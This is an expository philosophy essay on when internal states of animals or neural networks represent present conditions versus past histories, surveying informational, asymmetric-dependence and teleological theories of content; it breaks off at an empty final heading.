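# Indicator Content and Historical Content: When an Internal State Represents a Present Condition and When It Represents a Past History

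## Representation, content and the two roles of history

Indicator content and historical content are two kinds of content that an internal state of an animal or machine might have. A state with indicator content is about present conditions, as a thermometer reading is about the current temperature of a room. A state with historical content is about past events, particularly those that produced it. Tree rings, which record a tree's past growth, are a natural but imperfect comparison. The distinction belongs to the philosophy of mind and the theory of cognitive science. It becomes difficult to apply to learned structures, such as the connections in a brain or an artificial neural network, because past events shaped them but they operate on current input.

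The vocabulary comes from the study of mental representation. A pedestrian who sees an approaching cab can step out of its way or hail it, although the cab is in the street and the seeing happens inside the pedestrian's head. A popular explanation of how the seeing connects to the cab is that the pedestrian is in a mental state that stands in for the cab, called a representation. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science introduces this explanation with the same example.

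Egan, in *How to Think about Mental Content*, explains that representations are physical, so they can cause things, and that they also have meaning. The physical side is the vehicle, such as a pattern of firing neurons or a voltage in a chip. The meaning is the content, which is what the vehicle represents. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, gives the example of a cook who works out how much pasta to boil and thinks that each person needs 150 grams. The content of the thought is that each person needs 150 grams. This is also the thought's correctness condition, since the thought is correct if each person does need that much and incorrect otherwise. If the guests actually need 200 grams each, the thought has the same content but is incorrect, and the cook has misrepresented how much they need.

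Misrepresentation of this sort is the main test for any theory of content, because much of what looks like representation in nature does not allow for it.

### Carrying information and representing

Smoke coming from the windows of a house raises the probability that there is a fire inside. In that minimal sense, the smoke carries information about the fire. Shea calls this correlational information, and it requires no mind or purpose. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review of how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists understand representation, gives the examples of a fast heartbeat, which carries information about excitement, and green leaves, which carry information about past sunlight. The leaves show that such information can concern the past as well as the present.

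Many later writers start from the distinction between natural and non-natural meaning that Grice (1957) drew in *Meaning*. Certain spots on the skin mean measles in the natural sense, so one cannot sensibly say that the spots mean measles but the patient doesn't have it. Three rings on the bell of a bus mean, in the non-natural sense, that the bus is full, and a passenger can add without contradiction that the conductor has made a mistake and there are plenty of seats. This is the test that matters for a theory of content, because it shows that natural meaning cannot be false. Grice also noted that one can put the meaning of the rings in quotation marks ("the bus is full") and ask what the conductor meant by them, but neither makes sense for the spots.

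Grice's explanation of the bus bell does not carry over to brains. He traced non-natural meaning to a speaker who intends to produce an effect in an audience through the audience's recognition of that intention. Cells in the visual cortex have no such intentions, yet thoughts can be wrong, as the bell can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* describes the resulting project as explaining how a purely physical system could contain states that can be false and whose meaning, unlike that of the sign "%", does not come from a social arrangement.

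Shea's correlational information is looser than Grice's natural meaning, because smoke can carry information about a fire by making one probable, even when there is no fire. Fred Dretske, the philosopher who did most to build a theory of content on information, began with a stricter definition that excludes such cases. Shea's looser definition still does not allow for error. If the smoke in a house comes from a smoke machine, something improbable has happened, but the smoke has not misrepresented anything.

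In a thought experiment from Baker and colleagues, one person looks at the world normally and another looks through prisms that flip the image. At first the second person reaches left for things that are on the right, and the obvious explanation is that their visual system misrepresents where those things are. But if information is measured as statistical dependence, both people's internal states carry exactly the same amount of information about the scene, so the amount of information cannot explain why only one of them misrepresents it.

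Information is also too plentiful to determine content. Shea points out that a single state correlates with many conditions at once, and that its content need not be the one with which it correlates best. If someone believes there is milk in the fridge, it is more likely that they have been thinking about food than that there is milk in the fridge, but the belief is about the milk. Similarly, a glimpse of wings overhead makes it more probable that the bird is an eagle or a crow than that it is an eagle. If a state always represented the most probable condition, its content would be so broad that it could hardly ever be false.

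Correlation is therefore not enough for representation, and philosophers disagree about what else is needed. One popular answer is use. The part of a system that uses a state to guide further processing or behaviour is the state's consumer. In a beehive, the consumers are other bees, which watch a returning forager's dance and fly to where it indicates nectar. Inside an animal, the consumer is another part of the same animal. A rat finds food with the help of hippocampal cells whose firing depends on the rat's location. If those cells fire as they would at some other spot, the rat sets off in the wrong direction and misses its meal. When a state is used in this way, an error in it can make the behaviour fail. For this reason Ruth Millikan and David Papineau, whose theories Shea takes as the closest forerunners of his own, make the consumer central. On their view, what a state represents depends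 on what its consumer needs to be the case for the resulting behaviour to succeed.

Fields use the word "representation" differently. Baker and colleagues report that in machine learning, almost any internal state that depends on the input is called a representation of it, whether or not anything downstream uses that dependence. This usage is fine for many purposes, but it doesn't separate states that represent a past event from states that merely carry information about it. If carrying information were enough, every scar would represent the accident that caused it.

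### What a state is about, and what makes it so

For any state with content, we can ask what it is about and what makes it about that. Shea assigns these questions to different levels. An object-level theory specifies the contents, for instance that the map-like activity in a rat's hippocampus refers to places. A meta-level theory specifies the facts that make the activity refer to places, if it does.

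History can be part of what a representation is about, and it can also be part of what makes the representation about that thing. Confusion begins when one role is mistaken for the other. Dennis Stampe, whose 1977 paper on linguistic representation helped start the modern discussion, gave an example of the second role. A photograph of Judy resembles her identical twin, Trudy, just as closely. It is apparently a picture of Judy because she, not Trudy, played the right causal part in its production. That is a fact about the print's past, but it does not follow that the print is about its past, such as the shutter or the developing fluid.

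Once the questions are apart, the answers can combine in four ways.

| | About a present condition | About the past |
|---|---|---|
| **Present covariation makes it so** | A thermometer reading: the temperature now | Tree rings: the tree's years of growth (information only) |
| **Past events make it so** | A detector that got its job through learning: the light is on | A memory of a particular event: that event |

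The height of a thermometer's column covaries with the temperature, so the reading carries information about the temperature now, and we can see why without knowing the instrument's past. *Building Belief* (Stich, 1990), a commentary on Dretske, describes the similar case of the two-metal strip in a thermostat, which bends as the room warms. The bending indicates the temperature, but on Dretske's view the strip represents the temperature only because a designer built it into a device in which its job is to indicate the temperature. Much the same is true of a thermometer, since calling its reading wrong relies on the job its maker gave it, which is a historical fact. The thermometer therefore belongs in the top row for the information it carries. It is harder to say whether covariation alone could ever give it content.

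A tree normally adds one ring a year, so the number of rings in a stump covaries with the tree's age at its death. This is the same general kind of link as the thermometer's, but the condition it tracks lies in the past. By the standards above, the rings only carry information about those years and do not represent them, because nothing in the tree counts the rings or acts on the count. Stich remarks that most indicators in nature go unused in this way.

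Stampe nevertheless used tree rings as a model of representation because he wanted room for error. The link between rings and years has exceptions. In a very bad year a tree may not grow enough to form a new ring, so a twelve-year-old tree may have only eleven. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, Stampe proposed that *n* rings mean that the tree was *n* years old when it died if conditions were normal. The eleven rings then mean eleven years although the tree lived for twelve, which looks like a misrepresentation.

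Jerry Fodor raised two objections to this kind of appeal to normal conditions. First, even if a state means one definite thing under normal conditions, it need not mean the same thing under abnormal ones, which is when the theory needs it to. Second, the content could equally be "eleven years under normal conditions" rather than "eleven years", and the bad season would not falsify that. The tree raises a further difficulty, because it is hard to say what would make a drought abnormal except that it upsets the count, and the count matters to a dendrochronologist but not to the tree. The rings are best treated as a clear case of information about the past but a doubtful case of content about it.

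A rat in a training box learns to press a bar when a light comes on, because pressing then delivers food. Some internal state of the rat already covaried with the light before training. On Dretske's account, as Stich tells it, conditioning connects this state to bar-pressing because the state indicates that the light is on, and so gives it the function of indicating this. Past training has made the state a representation, but it represents that the light is on now. Stich doubts that the notion of a function can settle the content so exactly, and asks why the state doesn't instead represent that pressing the bar will produce food. The alternatives he offers still concern the current state of the box and what a press would do, not the rat's past training.

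Someone who remembers a first kiss seems to be in a state about a past event, though philosophers of memory disagree about this. One of the traditional views that *Reconstructing Memory* describes is that what a person remembers is a mental representation whose content is the past event. If that view is right, history plausibly plays both roles in memory. If two afternoons were so alike that a memory fit both, it would presumably be a memory of whichever one produced it, just as the photograph is of Judy because of her part in making it.

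The table shows that a state can have its content because of its past without that content being about the past, as with the rat's detector. It also shows that something can be linked to the past without particular past events fixing its content, since the rings carry their information through a general regularity of growth. The second point is weaker because the rings are not a full case of representation.

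"Indicator content" and "historical content" are descriptive labels for these possibilities, and the pair appears to have no settled use in the literature. Indicator content is content about a present condition, carried by a state that reliably covaries with that condition. If Dretske is right, the rat's detector has indicator content. Historical content is content about the past events, or the kind of past events, that produced the state. History-fixed content is content that a state has because of its past, whatever that content is about, and it covers everything in the bottom row.

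Related terms are easy to misread. *Explaining Content* (2024) defends a "causal-historical view" on which causal relations determine what a mental representation means. "Historical" there describes what fixes the content, without specifying what the content is about. Paul Skokowski's term in *Structural Content* (2004) instead classifies content by where it resides, in connections formed by a learning history.

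### Weights and activations

An artificial neural network consists of simple units with connections between them. Each unit has an activation, a number for how strongly it is responding at the moment. Each connection has a weight, a number that scales the signal passing along it. Activation flows from input units through intermediate ("hidden") units to output units. During learning, the weights change until the network does its task well. In ordinary use afterwards, the weights stay fixed while the activations change with every input. The weights correspond roughly to the strengths of the synapses between neurons in a brain.

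A tiny network shows the division of labour. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one with two input units and a single output unit, which computes the logical "and". Let each input *x* be 0 or 1, give both connections a weight of 1, and let the output unit switch on when

*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ ≥ 2.

With only the first input on, the sum is 1 and the output unit stays off, because it needs both inputs to switch on. Suppose training then raises both weights to 2. The same input now gives a sum of 2, so the output unit switches on, and the network computes "or" instead of "and". The difference in the response comes entirely from the weights, which training changed.

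In symbols, let *H* be the learning history, *W* the weights, *x* the present input and *a* the resulting activation. *H* produces *W*, and after that

*a* = *f*(*W*, *x*).

The formula does not contain *H*. A network whose signals run only forwards gives the same output for the same input, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on connectionism notes, unless someone retrains it. Networks with loops can also carry activation from one moment to the next, which gives them a short-term memory. Training can influence a forward-running network's current behaviour only through *W*.

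It is easier to say what activations might represent than what weights might. An activation is at least a candidate for indicator content if it covaries with something in the current input and later units use it. *Problems of representation I* (Ryder, 2009) distinguishes active representations, such as a current perception, from stored ones, such as memories. Weights are the obvious candidates for stored representations, but the distinction does not establish that they have content at all, or what that content would be. The two weights of 2 might be the result of a hundred small adjustments or of one large one, and the finished network would respond identically either way. It remains an open question whether the weights represent the training that produced them, some present condition that the training fitted them to, or nothing.

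## How a state indicates a present condition

An activation in a network, or a burst of firing in a brain, can have indicator content only if it covaries with some condition in the world. Fred Dretske's 1981 book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* set a very strict standard for this. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, restates the central definition. A signal *r* carries the information that *s* is *F* when

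P(*s* is *F* | *r*, *k*) = 1 and P(*s* is *F* | *k*) < 1.

Here P(... | ...) is the probability of the first item given the second, and *k* is what the receiver already knows about the possibilities. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank if its reading makes this certain when it was not certain before. A driver who already knows that the tank is full learns nothing about the petrol from the gauge.

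The probabilities must also reflect a lawful regularity. Suppose two rooms are both at 72°F. A thermometer in one room carries information only about that room, because it would not read 72 unless that room were at 72°F, and the temperature next door does not affect it. Scarantino's *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker* reports that Dretske later relaxed this requirement to allow any non-accidental condition that explains why the correlation persists.

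A state can also indicate a past condition, as tree rings do. Fingerprints on a gun carry information about who handled it, just as a ringing phone carries the information that someone is calling now.

### Certainty or a higher probability

Dretske had several reasons for insisting on a probability of 1. If 0.9 were enough, a signal could make it 0.91 probable that a ball is red and 0.91 probable that it is large, but only about 0.83 probable that it is both, if the two are independent. The signal would then carry each piece of information but not their combination. In a chain of messages, each message could make the previous one 0.91 probable while the last left the original event less than 0.9 probable, so the chain would lose the information even though no single step did. Dretske also saw no principled way to choose a lower threshold. If someone draws a ball at random from a bag of 94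 red balls and 6 white ones, we don't know that it is red.

Suppes, in *Probability and information*, replied that we should expect the first two results. A conclusion that rests on several uncertain premises deserves less confidence than any one of them, and information decays as people copy it. He added that every real particle counter misses some particles and gives some false alarms, but it would be absurd to say that an experiment using one conveyed no information. The bag-of-balls example is harder to dismiss, but it concerns knowledge, and a theory of representation can allow a state to represent something without giving knowledge of it.

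Dretske defended his definition by arguing that we always hold some things fixed when we assess an instrument. The spring in a voltmeter could weaken, or a prankster could interfere with the wires. If every such possibility counted, no instrument would carry information, so he excluded variations in what he called channel conditions. He admitted that deciding which conditions are stable enough to qualify is partly arbitrary or pragmatic. Scarantino argues that this exclusion doesn't rescue the definition. Even if a doorbell's wiring is sound, children sometimes ring and run away, so a ring doesn't make it certain that a visitor is at the door.

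Skokowski (1996) gives a simpler version in *Mental Content and the Causal History of Neural Substrates*. B carries information about A if A causes B and B occurs only if A occurs. His example is a network that recognises chairs from camera images. The chair-shaped pattern in the input layer carries the information that a chair is in front of the camera, if only chairs produce that pattern. Skokowski allows for rare exceptions, such as an Ames chair, a set of separate pieces that look like a chair from one viewpoint. But a single exception makes "only if" false, so in practice he relies on a high probability that a chair is present when the pattern occurs.

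Like Shea, Scarantino drops the requirement of certainty. On his view, a signal only has to change the probability of a condition relative to some background data, which fits real detectors much better.

### A detector for chairs

Suppose a detector fires for 95% of the chairs it meets and for 2% of other objects. If *p* is the proportion of objects that are chairs, the probability that there is a chair, given a firing, is

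P(chair | firing) = 0.95*p* / (0.95*p* + 0.02(1 − *p*)).

The table applies this to 10,000 objects in two different places.

| | 10% of objects are chairs | 1% of objects are chairs |
|---|---|---|
| Firings at chairs | 950 | 95 |
| Firings at other objects | 180 | 198 |
| Probability of a chair, given a firing | about 84% | about 32% |

The detector works the same way in both places, but most of its firings in the second are false alarms because so many more objects there can cause one.

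On Dretske's definition, a firing in either place fails to carry the information that a chair is present. It would carry that information in a third place that contained other objects but none of the kinds that fool the detector. On Scarantino's view, a firing carries information about chairs in both places, since it raises the probability of a chair from 10% to 84% in the first and from 1% to 32% in the second. He recommends measuring this information by the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old one, which gives about 3.1 bits for the first place and 5.0 for the second. The firing carries more information where it is less trustworthy because the measure reflects the relative change in probability rather than the resulting probability alone.

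We could also measure covariation in the other direction, by the probability that the detector fires given a chair. Roche and Sober distinguish theories of these two kinds in *Disjunction and Distality*. The probability of firing given a chair is 95% in both places, however common chairs are. But the 95% and 2% figures are averages over the objects the detector meets, and in a showroom full of stools the 2% would probably be much higher. We still have to choose an environment to say how well the detector covaries with chairs.

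Philosophers illustrate this problem with a driver in a county full of barn façades. The Informational Turn's *Dretske's Account of Knowledge Against Some Epistemological Cases* gives a version with nine façades and one real barn, so when the driver sees what looks like a barn, the probability that it is one is only one-tenth. If we count over the whole country instead, the probability might be close to 1. The driver's visual state is the same either way, and nothing about it determines which area we should count over.

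The period matters in the same way, since the chairs in a hall may be in storage all summer. Robert Rupert's Best Test Theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, uses the individual's own life to settle the choice. The theory covers only terms for natural kinds, such as species and chemical substances. It counts an individual's actual encounters with each kind and how often each kind triggered a given state. If the state occurred in four of six encounters with one kind, in all three encounters with another and in one of four with a third, it refers to the second kind. Such a state could be about what is present now, but its content would be history-fixed, in the terms used earlier, because past encounters would determine what it is about.

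Covariation doesn't require a detector to have a long past of its own, since one assembled this morning could covary with chairs as well as an old one does. Roche and Sober require only that the probabilities be objective, and leave open what they consist in. If the probabilities are frequencies, they depend on facts about many objects over a period of time, not just on the detector's state at one moment. If they are tendencies that depend on present laws and surroundings, they need not involve past events, but we still have to specify which surroundings count.

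### What covariation does not settle

Even if everyone agreed on the environment and the period, covariation would not explain error, as the smoke machine showed. In *Representation and mental representation*, Rupert (2018) applies Dretske's definition to a state that usually responds to cows but sometimes to horses. The state does not make it certain that there is a cow, so it indicates only that there is a cow, a horse or something else that can trigger it. Because this content covers every possible trigger, no triggering of the state can count as a mistake.

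This is the disjunction problem, which Jerry Fodor made famous in 1984. Suppose an animal meets 100 dogs and enters a certain state in 90 of these encounters. It also meets 40 foxes at dusk and enters the same state in 10 of those. We would like to say that the state means *dog* and that the animal was wrong ten times. However, a dog was present on 90% of the occasions when the state occurred, whereas a dog or a fox at dusk was present on all of them. If a state represents whatever is most probable given the state, this one represents *dog or fox at dusk* and is never wrong.

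Measuring in the other direction, from condition to state, seems to help. The state occurs in 90% of encounters with dogs but in only 71% of encounters with dogs or foxes at dusk (100 out of 140), so *dog* now scores higher. But this measure does badly at identifying how far along the causal chain the content lies. A dog causes a pattern on the retina, which causes the state. If the dog affects the state only through the pattern, and some dogs don't produce the pattern because they are in shadow, the state will occur more reliably with the pattern than with dogs. The measure therefore implies that the state represents the retinal pattern rather than the dog.

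Roche and Sober show that this difficulty is fairly general. They examined eight basic theories that use only causes and probabilities, along with 240 combinations of them. On some of the theories, the state can represent *dog* rather than *dog or fox*, and on some it can represent *dog* rather than the retinal pattern, but none allows both. The test was lenient, since a theory had to give the right answer on only one possible set of probabilities. They did find one formula that passes, which squares the probability of a condition before and after the signal and compares the difference between the squares. But there is no obvious reason to square the probabilities, and the formula fails a slightly stricter test in which dogs and foxes both make the state more probable.

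Peter Schulte proposed that a perceptual state is about a distant object, such as a snake, only if it is produced by a constancy mechanism, a process that gives the same result for the same object even when the retinal image varies. The proposal is attractive because a state that correlates with snakes seen from any angle doesn't correlate with any single retinal pattern. But the state may correlate just as well with "one or another of the retinal patterns that snakes produce", which brings back the disjunction problem. Schulte adds a "naturalness" condition to deal with such disjunctions. *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* criticises this condition as ad hoc.

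Some states may also be wrong every time they occur. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses Angela Mendelovici's example of a state that represents *intrinsically heavy*. Nothing is intrinsically heavy, but the same sorts of object could trigger the state each time, and the state could explain why someone wrongly expects a boulder to be hard to lift on the moon. The state would covary with those objects, but not with what it represents. Mendelovici claims only that such cases are possible. If they are, some content does not come from covariation with the thing represented.

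### Normal conditions

One way to exclude the foxes is to count only what triggers the state under normal conditions, such as good light, a short distance and a clear view. In those conditions the animal shouldn't confuse foxes with dogs. If it still does, perhaps its state always meant something broader than *dog*, such as *member of the dog family*.

Fodor's objections to the tree-ring account also apply here, since the state might mean something else at dusk, or its content might include the good light. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that requiring normal conditions doesn't solve the causal chain problem, since dogs produce retinal patterns in good light too. The requirement also doesn't exclude a question such as "What kind of animal is named Fido?", which can make someone think of a dog under normal conditions. The encyclopedia's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content*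 point out that this person has made no mistake, so the disjunction problem is wider than the problem of error.

We probably also cannot specify normal conditions without using history. If "normal" means usual, we again have to choose an environment and a period, and an animal that hunts at dusk usually sees in poor light. If it means the conditions in which the state does its job, we need to explain how the state got that job. Many philosophers base this explanation on a learning period or biological function, but then they no longer rely on present covariation alone.

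### Asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own solution was an attempt to do without both normal conditions and history. He proposed that foxes trigger the state only because dogs do. If dogs did not trigger it, foxes would not either, but if foxes stopped triggering it, perhaps because the animal's eyesight improved, dogs would still do so. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, a state means *dog* if

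1. it is a law that dogs cause the state;
2. anything else that causes the state does so only because dogs do, and not the other way round; and
3. this dependence holds at a single time.

The third condition is meant to handle cases like Pavlov's. A bell makes a dog salivate only because food did so first, but salivation is not a thought about food. The condition therefore depends on whether breaking one link now would also break the other, not on the order in which the links arose.

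The theory gives the answer we wanted for foxes at dusk and handles the question about Fido the same way, but it has more trouble with microelectrodes. An electric current can make neurons fire whether or not dogs can, so the state has a cause that doesn't depend on dogs. An experimenter could presumably produce almost any brain state this way, so the second condition would rarely hold.

The causal chain is a problem here too. If dogs triggered the state through only one retinal pattern, the link from dogs would depend on the link from the pattern. Dogs that came to look different would no longer trigger the state, though the pattern still would, but if the pattern stopped triggering it, dogs would stop too. The theory would then imply that the state means the pattern. In reality, dogs trigger the state through many patterns, as well as barks and smells, so no single link supports all the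 others, and the theory seems to give the state no content.

It is also hard to explain why the link from foxes should depend on the link from dogs. We can't say that foxes trigger the state because the animal takes them for dogs, since this assumes that the state already means *dog*, which the theory was supposed to explain. Suppose we look only at the mechanism, and it responds to pointed ears and a muzzle. If we disable this response, dogs and foxes both stop triggering the state. We could add a finer test to exclude either foxes or dogs while keeping the other, and nothing in the mechanism makes one of these changes a repair and the other a fault.

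Fodor's defenders could reply that the dependence is a basic fact that needs no explanation. But then it is hard to see how anyone could find out which way it runs in a particular brain. If the animal had learned to use the state to recognise dogs, that would be a reason to call the first change a repair. However, this reason relies on the animal's past, which the theory was meant to do without.

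## How past learning or selection fixes what a state means

Several theories of content openly rely on the past. The animal that confuses foxes with dogs, here a farm cat, can illustrate all of them. When the cat was a kitten, the farm's dogs often chased it, and it learned to run up a tree whenever a certain state of its visual system, D, occurred. Only dogs triggered D in those months. Now the cat is grown, and a harmless fox triggers D, so the cat runs up the tree. We would like to say that D means *dog* and that the cat has made a mistake.

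### The learning period

In his 1981 book, Dretske separated the period when an individual learns to use a state from the rest of the individual's life. During this period, correction and experience shape the state until it occurs only when a certain condition holds. The state then carries the information that the condition holds, and this becomes its meaning. It keeps that meaning even if something else later triggers it. While the kitten was learning, D carried the information that a dog was present, so D means *dog*, and it is in error when the fox triggers it.

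Fodor made two objections to this in *Psychosemantics* (1987). The first is that learning has no clear end. Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, supports this with studies of experts, who keep improving for decades. If the cat is still learning when it meets the fox, the fox is part of the learning period and D means *dog or fox at dusk*. Dretske could reply that the boundary is merely vague, like the end of childhood, but the content would then be vague too, because whether the cat has made a mistake depends on which side of the boundary the fox falls.

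The second objection is that a fox straying into the yard at dusk during the learning period would also have triggered D. The training therefore linked D to foxes at dusk as well as to dogs, and it was only luck that no fox came. Dretske cannot easily ignore this possibility, because he defined information by lawful regularities and not by what happened to occur. He could exclude it if no foxes lived in the area, but then what D means would depend on how large an area we consider, which is the problem we met with the barn façades.

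In *Furnishing the Mind* (2002), Jesse Prinz proposes that a concept refers to a kind of thing if things of that kind reliably trigger it and at least one of them originally caused it to form. He calls this original cause the incipient cause. Dogs were the incipient cause of D, so D refers to dogs. Only actual causes count, so foxes that might have come make no difference. However, the first dog was also a mammal and perhaps a collie, and the light it reflected helped to cause D as well, so Prinz still needs a way to choose among these candidates. His theory also seems to imply that if the kitten had formed D on meeting a fox, D would refer to foxes even if every later encounter had been with a dog.

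### Recruitment

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske relied on functions instead of a learning period. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, the idea is roughly that a state represents a condition if learning recruited the state to cause a movement because it indicated that condition. The rat's light detector was one example.

1. D already tends to occur when a dog is near.
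2. The kitten sometimes climbs when D occurs, and this ends the chase.
3. The connection from D to climbing grows stronger as a result. It would not have done so if D had occurred at random.
4. D now has the function of indicating dogs, because it was by indicating dogs that D gained control over climbing.
5. When the fox triggers D, D fails to perform this function and misrepresents the fox as a dog.

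Dretske distinguished two kinds of cause to explain what content contributes to behaviour. When someone presses a switch and the hall light comes on, the press is the triggering cause, because it makes the light come on at that moment. The electrician's wiring is a structuring cause, because it explains why pressing the switch turns on the light instead of ringing a bell. In the cat, D triggers the climb, and the structuring cause is that D indicated dogs during training, which explains why D leads to climbing at all.

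The distinction helps answer a common complaint about historical theories, that content fixed by the past cannot affect behaviour now. Hundertmark (2023), in *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics*, lists several critics who make this complaint. Dretske could agree that the firing of neurons, and not their history, moves the cat's legs. But what those neurons used to indicate is part of why they control climbing.

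Recruitment has a problem with how closely D must track dogs while the cat is learning. Suppose, more realistically, that D occurred 50 times. A dog triggered it 47 times and a calf in the mist triggered it three times, and 30 of the dogs gave chase. On Dretske's strict definition, D did not indicate dogs, because its occurrence did not guarantee that a dog was there, so learning could not have recruited it for indicating them. A weaker definition allows too many candidates. D correlated perfectly with four-legged animals (50), slightly less well with dogs (47) and much less well with animals about to give chase (30), yet *animal about to chase* is closest to the reason climbing helped. As Buckner points out in setting out this dilemma, conditioning is sensitive only to how well a stimulus predicts reward or punishment, and all the candidates predict these to some extent.

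Dretske had already met a similar difficulty in 1986 with certain ocean bacteria. They contain tiny magnets that direct them towards magnetic north and so down to sediment with little oxygen, where they can live. Someone holding a bar magnet nearby can lead them upward and kill them. We could say that the magnets misrepresented where the sediment is, or that their function is to indicate the local magnetic field, which they did perfectly.

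Dretske's solution was to require that a creature be able to learn new ways of detecting the same thing. The cat can learn to respond to a dog's barking and smell as well as its shape, so no fixed list of retinal patterns and sounds covers everything that the cat's internal state D might come to respond to. D would therefore mean *dog* rather than any item or combination of items on such a list. Barry Loewer objected that learning stops at death, when the list is complete. The requirement also seems to exclude misrepresentation by innate perceptual systems. By 1988 Dretske no longer treated learning as necessary for content, but he still required it for content that explains behaviour.

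### Selected functions

Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander take their idea of a function from biology. A heart's function is to pump blood because past hearts helped their owners by pumping it, and natural selection favoured hearts for that reason. Hearts also thump, but thumping isn't their function because it didn't contribute to their selection. A diseased heart still has the function of pumping blood even if it can no longer do so. An internal state can likewise have a function that it fails to perform.

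The kitten had to learn D, so natural selection did not produce it directly. Millikan argues that learned states derive their functions from the mechanisms that produce them. An octopus can make a skin pattern that no octopus has made before, and the pattern still has the function of hiding it against that particular background, because selection favoured the pattern-making mechanism for providing concealment. In the same way, D can derive a function from an evolved learning mechanism. Other philosophers treat learning itself as a kind of selection. Justin Garson argues that selection can occur among items that don't reproduce, as long as some persist and others don't.

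For Millikan, D's content depends on what its consumer needs. Climbing helped the kitten only when an animal was about to chase it, so D means roughly *animal about to chase*. D is therefore in error when a friendly old dog triggers it, as it is with the harmless fox. D doesn't have to correlate closely with chases, because being right 30 times out of 50 could be enough to make climbing worthwhile.

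This approach seems to put too much into the content. A fly is no use to a frog if the fly carries a deadly infection or if a crow is waiting to eat the frog, but it would be odd to say that the frog represents the absence of infections and crows. Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu suggests that the approach can also give the wrong content altogether. These imaginary creatures are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a state that occurs in response to red. They enjoy the state so much that they climb a hill each morning to see something red, such as the rising sun. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and selection favours the mutation for that reason alone. Millikan accepts that, on her theory, the state means that there are fewer snorf in that direction. Yet a kimu might never have seen a snorf, and would eagerly join a crowd of them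 if there were a red flag in the middle.

Neander looks instead at what causes the state. Selection can favour a system for responding to something only if the system can respond to it. The kimu's eyes respond to red and not to the absence of snorf, so on her theory the state means *red*. She developed the theory for perceptual states. If we extend it to learned ones, D means something like *dog-shaped animal*, because the cat's visual system responds to how a dog looks and moves, not to whether it will give chase. To rule out the retinal pattern as the content, Neander adds that the system responds to the pattern as a means of responding to the animal, not the reverse.

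A drawback of taking D to mean "dog-shaped animal" is that fewer cases count as mistakes. If a fox has the right shape, the cat is correct to treat it as a dog-shaped animal. D would still misrepresent if something quite different triggered it. Some brain-damaged frogs make a similar error when they try to catch their own limbs.

### Stabilised functions

Shea's theory includes learning from the start. He holds that an outcome is a stabilised function of a system if producing it in the past helps explain why the system produces it now. The explanation can involve natural selection, learning from feedback or the survival of the individual. He also requires that the system can produce the outcome in varied circumstances. The cat's climbing meets both conditions. The cat keeps climbing because climbing let it escape from dogs in the past, and it can escape from different parts of the yard by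 climbing different trees.

D's content is then the condition whose correlation with D explains how the cat manages to escape. That condition is probably that an animal is about to chase the cat, as on Millikan's theory. But Shea makes the correlation part of what fixes the content, while Millikan requires only that D matched the condition often enough to be useful.

The table gives a plausible reading of each theory and applies it to two encounters.

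| Theory | What D represents | Harmless fox at dusk | Friendly dog by day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning period (Dretske, 1981) | A dog is here | Mistake, unless the stray fox counts | Correct |
| Incipient cause (Prinz) | A dog is here | Mistake | Correct |
| Recruitment (Dretske, 1988) | A dog is here, or perhaps an animal about to chase | Mistake | Depends on which content D has |
| Selected function, by use (Millikan) | An animal here is about to chase | Mistake | Mistake |
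| Selected function, by cause (Neander) | A dog-shaped animal is here | Correct | Correct |
| Stabilised function (Shea) | An animal here is about to chase | Mistake | Mistake |

The theories disagree about what D represents, but on all of them D represents something about the cat's present surroundings, not the times dogs chased it as a kitten. Those chases explain why D has its content. In the terms used earlier, D's content is history-fixed, and it is also indicator content if D covaries reliably with the condition it represents.

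If content depends on usefulness, we should expect many learned states to represent present conditions. Whether it helps to climb a tree depends on the animal in the yard now, so learning favours states that track that animal. Some useful states would track the past instead. For example, a bird that stores grubs should leave any it buried long enough ago to have rotted. If learning gave one of the bird's states control over digging because that state tracked how long ago the bird buried the food, theories that base content on usefulness could treat the state as representing the past. It would represent the burying of the food, not the experiences that taught the bird to use the state.

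### A duplicate without a past

If content depends on history, a creature without a history has no content of this kind. In 1987, Donald Davidson imagined particles in a swamp forming, by chance, an exact physical duplicate of him, which philosophers call Swampman. Davidson's friends would notice no difference in its conversation. But neither learning nor selection has shaped Swampman, so on these theories its internal states are not about anything and cannot be true or false. Hundertmark describes this as the most frightening threat to historical theories.

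Everyone can agree that Swampman doesn't remember Davidson's childhood and is wrong if it thinks it is going home to its wife. People disagree mainly about states with present contents. If someone holds up a red cup, it's hard to believe that Swampman doesn't even seem to see something red.

Dretske replied by imagining a storm in a junkyard that accidentally assembles a copy of his old Toyota Tercel, identical except that the needle of its "fuel gauge" doesn't move with the amount of petrol in its "tank". Nobody designed the gauge to do anything, so it hasn't failed to do anything, even though we are tempted to call it broken. Dretske thought we should distrust our intuition about Swampman's thoughts for the same reason. The comparison works well for functions but is less convincing for experience. If Swampman is conscious, it presumably has a sensation of red, and it is difficult to see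 how it could have this without anything seeming red to it. Dretske accepted the consequence that Swampman isn't conscious either.

Millikan and Neander question whether intuitions about Swampman are relevant. People in 1700 would have called a liquid "water" if it looked and tasted like water, but they would have been wrong if it had a different chemical composition. Similarly, if a state needs a certain history to be a thought, Swampman's states may resemble thoughts in every way we can observe without being thoughts. Fodor objected that science should classify things by their causal powers, which Swampman shares with Davidson. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that classifying kidneys by causal powers would include Swampman's and exclude those of many people on dialysis.

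Shea's version makes the conclusion easier to accept. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026), he agrees that Swampman has no settled content at first, but holds that it can acquire content as it interacts with its surroundings and learns from feedback. A duplicate of the cat could do so by escaping from a few dogs. It is still strange that its first escape would involve no representation of a dog and a later one would, even though the same mechanism could produce both.

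### Functions without history

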